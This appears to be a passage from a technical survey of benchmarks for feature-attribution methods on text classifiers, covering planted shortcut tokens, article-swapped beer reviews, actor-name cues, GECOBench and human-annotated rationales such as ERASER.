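The filter also uses the noisy labels. If noise changed a row's label but the network still followed the labelling function, the benchmark discards the row, even though the answer key fits it. If the network did not follow the function but happened to match the changed label, the benchmark keeps the row. Comparing each prediction with the class that has the highest noise-free score would avoid both mistakes, and Katakam's benchmark already has those scores.

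## Inserting tokens that decide the label

Researchers can use a formula to label the rows of a table, but not to write realistic text such as a film review. For text benchmarks, they instead start with real sentences and control something about them, such as which document each sentence comes from or which extra tokens it contains.

### Hybrid documents and arithmetic

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built hybrid documents by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining them ten at a time. Suppose a classifier gives a positive label to a document that mixes sentences from positive and negative reviews. The attribution method gets a hit if the word it scores highest comes from a positive review.

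This test needs no annotators, and it accounts for evidence they would miss. In one collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learned to associate the name with that topic, but a person marking the relevant words in one of those posts did not mark it.

The ground truth is imprecise, however, because a positive review can contain negative sentences and many neutral words. On Yelp reviews, a randomly chosen word was a hit 66% to 70% of the time, depending on the network. The gradient's L2 norm did no better, at 61% to 70%, while a variant of LIME that samples short passages reached 91% to 94%. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the L2 norm does badly because it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. For example, when the class is positive, an angry sentence from a negative review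 can also have a large gradient.

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter ground truth. It joins only texts that the model classifies correctly, takes half of them from the class being explained, and measures the share of the attribution that has the right sign for the text it falls in. Chance is about 0.5. On DistilBERT, integrated gradients with the unknown-word token as baseline averaged 0.83 to 0.94 over three datasets, while gradient times input and the mean of the gradient vector stayed near 0.5. The test depends on signs, so it can't fairly assess the L2 norm, which is never negative.

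Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, wanted to know the exact amounts, so they replaced the words with numbers. They trained very small LSTMs to read a sequence of pairs such as

$$(0,\,0.9),\quad (0.7,\,0),\quad (0,\,0.6),\quad (0.5,\,0)$$

and to add the two numbers in the first slot. Here the sum is 1.2, and the correct attribution is 0.7 for the second pair, 0.5 for the fourth and zero for the others. In another task, the network subtracts the later number from the earlier one, so the correct scores are 0.7 and −0.5. The table gives the share of attribution that fell on the two relevant pairs.

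| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, best variant | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Contextual decomposition tracks how much of the network's internal state comes from a chosen input. Occlusion replaces one input at a time with zeros. Arras and colleagues think it failed on subtraction because every training example contained two relevant numbers.

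They left out the plain gradient because it performed poorly. We should expect this from a network that adds correctly. A small increase in the first slot raises the sum by the same amount at every position, including the empty ones, so the gradient doesn't show which positions hold the numbers.

They call the test necessary but not sufficient. A follow-up, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), supports this caution by reporting that layer-wise relevance propagation gave worse results when the LSTM had more memory cells.

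### How the protocol creates a shortcut

The protocol of Bastings and colleagues uses real text, as hybrid documents do, and adds a rule that determines the label exactly, as in the arithmetic tasks. The first step is to guess what a developer might need to find. Classifiers of film reviews, for example, can learn to rely on a rating such as "7 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The "7" means nothing without the other tokens, and their order matters. Bastings and colleagues therefore tested two shortcuts that need a pair of tokens and a simpler one that needs only one.

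The shortcuts use made-up tokens, such as "zeroa" and "onea", which are added to the model's vocabulary. The table shows how each shortcut would change the positive review "a charming and fun movie", whose original label is 1. The name "contexta" stands for a third made-up token.

| Shortcut | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | a charming and **zeroa** fun movie | 0 |
| Token in context | a charming and **zeroa** fun **contexta** movie | 0 |
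| Token in context, incomplete | a charming and **zeroa** fun movie | 1, unchanged |
| Ordered pair | a charming and **zeroa** fun **onea** movie | 0 |
| Ordered pair, reversed | a charming and **onea** fun **zeroa** movie | 1 |
| Ordered pair, incomplete | a charming and **zeroa** fun movie | 1, unchanged |

In the single-token version, the label is always 0 if the text contains "zeroa" and 1 if it contains "onea". In the token-in-context version, these tokens determine the label only if "contexta" is also present. In the ordered-pair version, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first, so neither token predicts the label by itself, as with XOR.

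To make a synthetic example with an ordered pair, a program randomly picks a real text, an order for the two tokens, and positions at most 50 tokens apart. It inserts the tokens and sets the label by the rule, regardless of the text's original label. The program adds one synthetic text to the training set for every five originals.

For the two-token shortcuts, the program also inserts just one of the tokens into some of the original texts and keeps their labels. Without these examples, the model might learn to treat any text with a made-up token as a separate kind of data.

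The next step is to train one model on the mixture and another of the same design on the original data. If both models pass the checks below, the attribution methods rank the tokens in new synthetic texts by their importance to the model trained on the mixture. Mean rank and precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, measure how close the made-up tokens are to the top of the ranking.

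### What the two checks establish

The model trained on the mixture should be almost perfectly accurate on texts that all contain the shortcut. In nine such tests for each type of model, Bastings and colleagues measured accuracies of at least 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. The model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts, and its accuracy was exactly 50%.

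Together, the checks are strong evidence that the first model uses the inserted tokens. The program chose the labels at random, so the rest of each text contains no information about them. The model therefore can't predict the labels from other words, the way a model trained on a table can use a column correlated with the intended one. It can still classify ordinary text, with a loss of at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on the original test sets.

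The checks don't show how much each token of a pair contributes. Every synthetic test text contains the whole shortcut, so a model that ignored "contexta" and always treated "zeroa" as decisive would also score 100%. It would mislabel some of the incomplete texts in the training data, but neither check includes those texts. A faithful attribution for such a model would rank "zeroa" first and "contexta" anywhere, and the benchmark would count half of it as wrong.

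The ordered pair has a similar problem, because an LSTM that reads from left to right could predict the label from the first made-up token alone. A researcher could test for this by deleting each token separately and measuring how the output changes.

### Results for BERT

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets with two classes each. SST2 contains short passages from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens. IMDB contains full reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. The table gives each method's precision for BERT.

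| Dataset and shortcut | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient, mean | Integrated gradients, zeros | Integrated gradients, mask | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
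| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient had the best precision on every two-token shortcut, although it is one of the simplest methods and some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. The mean of the same gradient vector reached only 0.34 to 0.46, whether the gradient was computed from the model's raw score or its probability. The coordinates of an embedding have no shared meaning, so positive and negative slopes can cancel in the mean. For example, the mean ranks a token with the gradient (0.1, 0.1) above one with the gradient (3, −3), because their means are 0.1 and 0. Their L2 norms are 0.14 and 4.2, which gives the opposite ranking.

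In all nine rows, gradient times input had the same precision as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so averaging the gradient over 100 or 1,000 points did not improve precision over using a single point. BERT rescales each embedding before using it, which may be why shrinking the embeddings towards zero reveals so little.

Precision and mean rank together suggest that gradient times input often gave the deciding token a large score with the wrong sign. On SST2 with a single token, it ranked the deciding token first in 29% of texts, but the token's mean rank was 17. In the other 71%, the average rank must have been about 24, which is close to last in texts this short. The same calculation for IMDB gives a rank of about 257, again near the bottom. Ranking the tokens by absolute value would probably have found many of the deciding tokens. The pattern is less clear on Toxicity.

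The benchmark also gives unsigned scores an advantage. In a hybrid document, sentences from the other class can also score highly, and the L2 norm doesn't indicate which class they support. In a synthetic text, the shortcut overrides everything else, so strong evidence for the other class hardly matters. These results show that the L2 norm is good at finding a token that decides the output, but not that it would work well on a review with arguments on both sides.

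LIME did worst on Toxicity with a token in context. Its precision was 0.59 and its mean rank was 77, so it usually found one of the tokens and ranked the other very low. The checks can't show whether LIME missed a token that the model needed or BERT relied almost entirely on one token. In the second case, LIME was right and the L2 norm got credit for a token that hardly affected the output.

### Results for LSTMs

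The ranking of the methods was quite different for the LSTM, as the precision scores show.

| Dataset and shortcut | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, zeros | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
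| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Gradient times input was perfect on single tokens but fell to 0.35 on IMDB with a token in context, a failure that testing only on single tokens would not have revealed. The method's mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 for random scores, so it must often have placed one of the two tokens near the bottom of its ranking.

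The L2 norm had a precision of about one half on every two-token shortcut, as it would if it reliably found one token of each pair. The LSTM may have ignored the other token in some cases, but not on Toxicity with a token in context, where a version of LIME that erases words instead of masking them reached a precision of 0.96. LIME could hardly have found both tokens unless erasing each one changed the output. Bastings and colleagues think the L2 norm works better on BERT because BERT has residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged and may make the gradient less noisy.

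The choice of metric matters here too. On Toxicity with a single token, the L2 norm's precision was only 0.37, but its mean rank was 2, so the deciding token was usually just below the top. On IMDB with a token in context, LIME and integrated gradients had better precision than the L2 norm, but their mean ranks were 76 or worse, compared with 22 for the L2 norm. The L2 norm would be the better choice for someone willing to read 22 tokens to find the whole shortcut.

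### Baselines, mask tokens and other settings

Changing a method's settings could affect precision as much as changing the method. For BERT on IMDB with a single token, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with the padding token, which fills unused space at the end of a text. The mask token was usually the best of the three baselines, but it wasn't always better than zeros.

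LIME's precision also depends on which token replaces the words it removes. On SST2 with a token in context, its precision for BERT was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's fine-tuning data includes the unknown-word token, while the mask token is used only in pretraining. LIME also needs enough altered copies of the text. On Toxicity with a single token, its precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000.

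Results can also depend on whether a gradient method explains the model's raw score or its probability $p$. At a single point, the slopes of the two differ only by the factor $p(1-p)$, as in the logistic regression in *OpenXAI*, so the choice leaves the ranking of the tokens essentially unchanged. Integrated gradients adds up slopes from many points, and the factor varies between them, giving little weight to points where the model is nearly certain. With the mask baseline, switching from the raw score to the probability lowered precision for BERT from 0.70 to 0.28 on Toxicity with a single token.

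A poor setting probably also explains much of an earlier result that made attribution look useless for finding shortcuts. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST training examples. The gradient gave the added word the highest score in 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients did so in 13.5%. The best version of their own method, which also uses the training examples most similar to the text, reached 99.0%.

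Bastings and colleagues point out that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each gradient vector to its mean. That can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results, because the mean still found the single token on SST2 in about 41% of cases under the Bastings protocol. Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added words that matched the existing label, so the rest of the review still predicted it and the model could rely less on "dragon" or "lizard". In that case, an attribution that ranked "superb" first may have been correct.

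In a user study, nine graduate students used the attributions for misclassified reviews to try to identify the adjectives, first names or pronouns that had served as shortcuts in training. They identified 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a version of the combined method. Even when a method ranks the right token highly, a developer still has to recognize it as a shortcut.

### Limits of artificial tokens

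A program that highlighted any made-up word would get a perfect score on the benchmark without running the model, because every test text contains the complete shortcut. Computing the L2 norm requires running the model, but the scores might still reflect something unusual about new tokens, such as embeddings learned from only a few thousand examples. Researchers could test this with the second model that the protocol already produces. That model never learned the shortcut, so a good method shouldn't keep ranking "zeroa" first for it. Texts with only one token of a pair would also test for false alarms.

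The shortcuts are also unusually strong, since they always determine the label and the model almost always follows them. Bastings and colleagues tested a version where the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, and the results were very similar. But real cues are often weaker. An actor's name might make a positive prediction somewhat more likely, in which case no token is clearly the correct answer.

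Each result comes from one trained model and one run. The gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large to be chance, but a smaller gap, such as that between 0.71 and 0.77, could be. All three tasks are in English and have two classes, and BERT-base, with 109 million parameters, is very small by current standards. The results for BERT and the LSTM differ, so the L2 norm may not work best on newer models.

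### Planted shortcuts in newer language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, describe the shortcuts in earlier work as extreme cases and use a weaker one. They inserted one actor's name into positive IMDB reviews and another's into negative ones, in only a small fraction of the training data, and then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. The name affects the predictions, but the model still uses the rest of the review. At 1%, the model followed the names almost completely.

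Because the planted name isn't the only correct answer, Eshuijs and colleagues don't require it to rank first. They compare its score with that of a random name in the same review, and measure how well the two sets of scores separate. A method that highlights every name would fail, so the test detects false alarms that the Bastings protocol misses. However, it ignores the signs of the scores, and a method could pass even if it ranked the planted name below a dozen other words.

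LIME and the team's own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both separated the names better than integrated gradients did. Head-based Token Attribution finds the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) that push the output towards a label, then traces their effect back to the tokens. It runs the model once, while LIME runs it 3,000 times. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method could mislead on other tasks, because a model may collect information about a whole sentence at the final full stop, and the method would then credit the full stop.

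Nobody appears to have published a test of the full Bastings protocol on a large language model. Recent work on such models mostly evaluates attributions by removing parts of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses SST2 and IMDB, two of the datasets that Bastings and colleagues used, but evaluates attributions for Llama and Mistral models by deleting and inserting tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes whole sentences from prompts to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, combines deletion with an answer key in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant tokens. The model under test may have used different tokens.

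The "Bumfuzzle" test in *XAI-Units*, in which one rare word triggers a fixed response, is the closest thing to a planted shortcut in a recent model. A single word is the easiest case, and the results for gradient times input on the LSTM showed that success with single words can be a poor guide to performance on pairs.

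## Making ordinary words decide the label

An attribution method might find a made-up token such as "zeroa" only because the token is unfamiliar to the model. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using some of the most common words in English. In their beer-review experiments, the label depends on whether a review's articles are "the" or "a".

Their method first gives each review a new label at random, so the original text no longer predicts the label. It then changes the articles to match the new label. "The beer has a thick head" becomes "The beer has the thick head" if the label is positive and "A beer has a thick head" if it is negative.

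### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose the program keeps each original label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. Consider a model that ignores the altered words, and let $q$ be the share of reviews for which its prediction matches the original label. When it matches, the prediction also matches the new label with probability $r$. When it doesn't, the probability is $1-r$. The model's expected accuracy on the new labels is therefore

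$$rq + (1-r)(1-q) \;\le\; \max(r,\,1-r)$$

The left side is a weighted average of $r$ and $1-r$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If $r$ is 0.8, a model that recovers every original label is right 80% of the time. If $r$ is 0.5, any model that ignores the altered words has an expected accuracy of 50%.

A model with a higher expected accuracy must use the altered words, because nothing else in the review contains any more information about the new label. Random labels rule out the problem in the tables with correlated columns, where a model could reach 95.5% accuracy without using the intended columns.

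A model could still beat the ceiling by luck on a small test set. With 1,000 reviews and $r = 0.5$, a model that ignores the articles has about a 3% chance of reaching 53% accuracy, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 60%.

A model's accuracy also gives a lower bound on how often the articles matter. Let $u$ be the share of reviews in which switching all the articles would change the prediction. In the other reviews, the model makes the same prediction for both versions, so it is right half the time. Its accuracy $a$ is therefore at most $u + (1-u)/2$, so $u$ is at least $2a - 1$. For a model with 97% accuracy, switching the articles would change the prediction in at least 94% of reviews.

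This doesn't show which articles the model uses. If a review has eight, the model might need only the first, so Zhou and colleagues mainly measure the share of the attribution that falls on all the altered words together.

### Cues that are missing from the input

The answer key also has to include places where a cue could have appeared but didn't. Suppose a hospital stamps a watermark in the corner of every X-ray that shows cancer. A model can predict "no cancer" because the corner is empty, and a faithful attribution would highlight the empty corner. An answer key that lists only the watermarks would count that highlight as an error. Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier image benchmarks, including Yang and Kim's, left out such places.

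Their own key is the union of all the regions the alterations could affect. They tested it on bird photographs, with alterations such as watermarks, blurring and changes of colour. SHAP did best, but on average put only 69% of its attribution in the correct regions, which covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better than the absence of one. LIME, for instance, can hide a watermark by covering part of an image, but is much less likely to create one where there was none.

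The rest of the input must not reveal the cue either. If a benchmark cuts a dog out of a photograph and marks only the dog's pixels as relevant, the outline of the hole still shows that a dog was there. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model could use this outline, and that an attribution highlighting it would then be correct.

Missing cues are harder to handle in text. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), a study of how language models learn shortcuts, gives an example in which positive reviews contain the word "honestly" and negative ones don't. A model then has good reason to predict "negative" when the word is missing, but there is no token for an attribution to credit. Switching between "the" and "a" mostly avoids this problem, because any review with articles contains a cue for one label or the other.

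### Attention on the beer reviews

For the text experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 beer reviews for training and 1,000 for testing, with $r = 0.5$. Their first model was an LSTM that reads each review in both directions and produces a vector $h_i$ for each word. An attention mechanism then combines the vectors:

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

The model predicts the label from $h$. Researchers have often treated the attention weights $a_i$ as an attribution, because a word with a larger weight contributes more of its vector to the sum.

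The model was more than 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. But they received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Someone looking at the attention weights would have had almost no reason to suspect that the articles decided the label.

In a second test, only the articles in one half of each review were informative. The program split each review at its midpoint and changed the articles in one half according to the label. For the other half, it randomly chose "the" or "a" and changed every article to that word. The table shows each group's share of the words and its average share of the attention over 11 training runs. The rest of the attention fell on other words.

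| Where articles are informative | Group of articles | Share of words | Average share of attention | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | Informative | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 points |
| First half only | Informative | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 points |
| First half only | Uninformative | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 points |
| Second half only | Informative | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 points |
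| Second half only | Uninformative | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 points |

Every model was more than 97% accurate, but the attention weights varied widely. In the first run with informative articles in the first half, attention fell almost entirely on those articles, but this did not persist in the ten further runs. The mean and standard deviation are roughly consistent with one run having over 90% of its attention on the informative articles and the others averaging about 8%. When the second half was informative, the uninformative articles received slightly more attention than the informative ones.

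A likely reason is that $h_i$ contains information about more than word $i$. The LSTM has already processed the words on both sides, so the vector for "head" can record that the previous word was "the". The model can then rely on the article while giving nearly all its attention weight to the noun.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention weights can hardly serve as attributions for understanding or debugging a model. Their results support this for the kind of network they tested. They didn't try gradients, LIME or SHAP on the reviews, so the experiment can't show whether those methods would have found the articles.

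### Rationale models

The structure of rationale models should prevent this problem. A selector picks some of the words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. One trains the selector by reinforcement learning, which rewards selections that lead to good predictions. The other, called continuous relaxation, replaces the yes-or-no choice of each word with a smooth approximation so that ordinary gradient training works.

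They trained the models to select a fixed share of the words, from 7% to 15% when all the articles were informative. Only 7.9% of the words are articles, so a model that selects 15% can't exceed 53% precision, and one that selects 7% can't exceed 89% recall. Both models came close to these limits, except that at the lowest rate the continuous-relaxation model tended to select the first few words of each review. It still included some articles and remained over 97% accurate.

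Both models did worse when only half the articles were informative. Almost all the words they selected were articles, but they included some uninformative ones and missed some informative ones. The problem was worse with reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues suggest its known training difficulties may be the cause. A person reading the selected words would wrongly think that articles throughout the review mattered.

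These mistakes have little effect on the models' accuracy, because a single informative article determines the label. After selecting one, the selector can fill the rest of its quota with almost any words. Although the classifier receives only the selected words, it can ignore some of them, so a rationale can contain words that had no effect on the prediction.

### Actor names and star ratings

The altered reviews don't always read naturally, even though they use ordinary words. One described a beer as "one of a best". *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* uses more varied cues, including groups of synonyms, writing styles and concepts, and has a setting that controls the strength of each.

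The correct attribution is less certain when the rest of the text also predicts the label. In their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues tried values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1. They treated the altered region and the rest of the image as two features and used Shapley values to calculate how much each contributed to the model's accuracy. For a model with perfect accuracy, the altered region's share should be at least $1.5 - r$. If $r$ is 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. This range is for the average over the whole dataset, so the right share for a particular image could fall outside it.

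The actor names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in film reviews are a more realistic cue. At the lowest level described in the previous section, 0.3% of the training data, only 72 reviews contained a planted name. No accuracy ceiling applies, because the reviews keep their original labels and the model can predict most of them from the text. Swapping the actors shows that the model uses the names. Accuracy on positive reviews falls by 30 points, so the name decided the prediction in at least 30% of those reviews.

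Their Head-based Token Attribution starts from the attention heads that push the model towards a label. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it attends to, so it can be split into one part per token. Apart from rescaling, the score of token $j$ is

$$s_j = \sum_{h} a^h_j \; v^h_j \cdot (u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $a^h_j$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the token, and $v^h_j$ is the vector the head takes from that token. Moving the output in the direction $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ raises the score of "positive" relative to "negative". Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to an actor's name and 0.3 to a comma. If the name's vector moves the output by 2 in that direction and the comma's by 0, their scores are 1.2 and 0. Attention weights alone would give the comma half as much credit as the name.

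Eshuijs and colleagues found that some of these heads lean towards a label before the model has processed the whole review. When they switched off the heads that responded to the shortcut, swapping names lowered accuracy by about 6 points instead of about 30. This is good evidence that those heads carry most of the name's effect, but weaker evidence about the token scores, because the vector at a token's position can also contain information from earlier words, as in the LSTM.

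Some cues are already in the data. Film reviews on IMDB sometimes include a rating such as "8/10", and Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether a BERT classifier used these numbers. Removing the rating changed the prediction in 9 of 100 test reviews. Replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed the prediction in 38.

They then counted how often an attribution method ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens. The gradient did so in 64% of reviews and integrated gradients in 78%, compared with 1.7% for random scores. Their combined method from the previous section reached 99%. But we can't treat the remaining 22% for integrated gradients as errors, because even the most extreme change to the rating left most predictions unchanged. In some reviews, five other words may have mattered more. The count also includes numbers from 1 to 10 that aren't ratings,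 such as the "2" in "2 hours".

### Gendered words in GECOBench

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) combine natural sentences with strict control over the cue. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. The model has to identify which version it is given. They tried to automate the editing with GPT-4, but it identified names and gendered terms inconsistently, so four annotators edited the sentences by hand.

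One dataset changes only the words for the grammatical subject, and the other changes every gendered word:

| Version | Subject only | All gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her Aunt. | She touches the heart of her Aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his Aunt. | He touches the heart of his Uncle. |
| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their Aunt. | They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling. |

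The altered gendered words are the ground truth, and the main metric is the share of attribution that falls on them. A method can therefore get a perfect score by highlighting only one of them, which is fair because the model may need only one.

Every other word appears equally often with each label, so this design also limits the accuracy of a model that ignores the altered words. Such a model makes the same prediction for all three versions of a sentence and gets exactly one right. BERT reached 98.7% accuracy on the second dataset even when Wilming and colleagues trained only its final layer. If the test set contains all three versions of each sentence, the altered words must affect BERT's predictions for at least 98% of the original sentences, by the same reasoning as for the beer reviews.

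However, the altered words include some verbs. "Touch" in place of "touches" is enough to identify the non-binary version, so if the model used the verb, a faithful attribution would be wrong according to a key that listed only pronouns and nouns. In the subject-only dataset, the word "his" in "She follows his advice" is irrelevant to the label but could still pull the model towards "male". An attribution that correctly showed this influence would also be wrong according to the key.

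Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, but most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on the correct words in the subject-only dataset. A variant of Pattern that measures how strongly each word is associated with the label in the data scored higher than all of them. This variant doesn't use the model and gives a word the same score in every sentence, so its first place shows that the benchmark measures data truth. Wilming and colleagues intend this and don't expect every useful method to do well.

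They also trained different parts of BERT to see how pretraining affects the scores. During pretraining, BERT learns to associate some roles and objects with "she" and others with "he". On the dataset with all gendered words altered, attributions matched the key better when the researchers retrained or fine-tuned the embeddings along with the final layer than when they trained only the final layer. Accuracy was similar throughout. They conclude that the embeddings contain gender bias and that this bias affects the attributions.

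The experiment doesn't isolate gender bias as the cause. Training the embeddings on this task mostly changes the words that predict the label, which could raise those words' scores even in a model with no bias. Fine-tuning the attention layers as well gave worse attributions than fine-tuning only the embeddings and final layer, but it also used a learning rate 2,000 times smaller, so the embeddings probably changed much less.

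Almost all methods gave much better attributions on a small network trained only on these sentences, and gradient times input nearly matched the Pattern variant. Wilming and colleagues note that this network can't have any gender bias from pretraining. But it has only one attention layer, so it mixes information between words far less than BERT does, which could make the relevant words easier to find.

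### Certainty about predictions and about scores

The tests differ in how much they establish about a model's behaviour. The table compares how often changing the cue changes the prediction. The figures for articles and gendered words are derived from the models' accuracy, and the others come from changing the cue directly.

| Cue | Share of texts in which changing it changes the prediction |
|---|---|
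| Articles in beer reviews | At least 94% |
| All gendered words, BERT with only its final layer trained | At least 98% |
| Subject's gendered words, same training | At least 85% |
| Actor's name in positive film reviews | At least 30% |
| Rating in film reviews | 38% |

Actor names and ratings are closer to the shortcuts a developer might find in practice, but an attribution method could be correct to rank one of them low for a particular review. Gendered words avoid this problem, and the sentences containing them read more naturally than the altered beer reviews.

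However, these figures describe predictions, and as with SynthGauss, a model's score can depend on features that don't affect its accuracy. Suppose BERT gives "She prepares dinner in the kitchen" a score of 5 for "female", with 4 points from "she" and 1 from "kitchen". Removing "kitchen" leaves the prediction unchanged, but a faithful attribution would still give it a fifth of the credit, and the benchmark would count that as an error. Randomly relabelling beer reviews leaves no systematic correlation between other words and the label for a new model to learn, but a pretrained model may already associate them.

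The journal version, *GECOBench* (2026), acknowledges that developers can't tell whether an unexpected attribution comes from bias in the model or from something else. They could test this by replacing "kitchen" with a more neutral word such as "room" and measuring the change in the score. If the score falls, the model was using the word and the attribution method was right to highlight it.

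## Highlights marked by human annotators

Unlike the planted cues in the previous two sections, marks from human annotators provide an answer key for unaltered text.

### How annotators mark the evidence

e-SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the premise "An adult dressed in black **holds a stick**" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, **empty-handed**". The label is "contradiction", and the words in bold are the rationale.

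*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined e-SNLI and six other datasets into one benchmark. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected similar marks for posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. In the table below, an agreement score of 0 means annotators agreed on the marks only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. The ERASER figures are Cohen's kappa. The HateXplain figure, from *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), is Krippendorff's alpha, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

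| Dataset | Task | Examples | Unit marked | Agreement | Is all the evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 9,889 | Passages | Not measured | In a subset |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from Wikipedia | 10,661 | Passages | 0.62 | In a subset |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 2,000 | Phrases | 0.71 | In the test set |
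| FEVER | Say whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | Sentences | 0.85 | Mostly |
| MultiRC | Say whether an answer to a question is true | 32,091 | Sentences | 0.73 | Mostly |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 10,917 | Phrases | 0.62 | Mostly |
| e-SNLI | Implies, contradicts or neither | 568,939 | Words | 0.74 | Mostly |
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive or normal | 20,148 | Words and phrases | 0.49 | No such requirement |

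The last column matters because an attribution can pick out real evidence that the annotator didn't mark. In the film reviews, the original marks cover about 7% of the validation text, while marks from annotators who looked for all the evidence cover 19%. Exhaustive marking is expensive, however. Medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes to mark each article for Evidence Inference, which cost about $13 per article. The "mostly" entries are also in some doubt. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, don't expect FEVER's marks to include all the relevant information.

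Some of the agreement figures are probably too high. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. The film reviews had two annotators, so a word presumably needed marks from both to win the vote. On average, only 69% of the words one annotator marked won the vote, so the other annotator left out nearly a third of them. The high figure for FEVER comes from only 24 documents.

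The annotation instructions also affect which words count as correct. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair, but in a neutral pair they were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis. If a model compares the two sentences, a faithful attribution for a neutral pair can therefore lose points for highlighting words in the premise.

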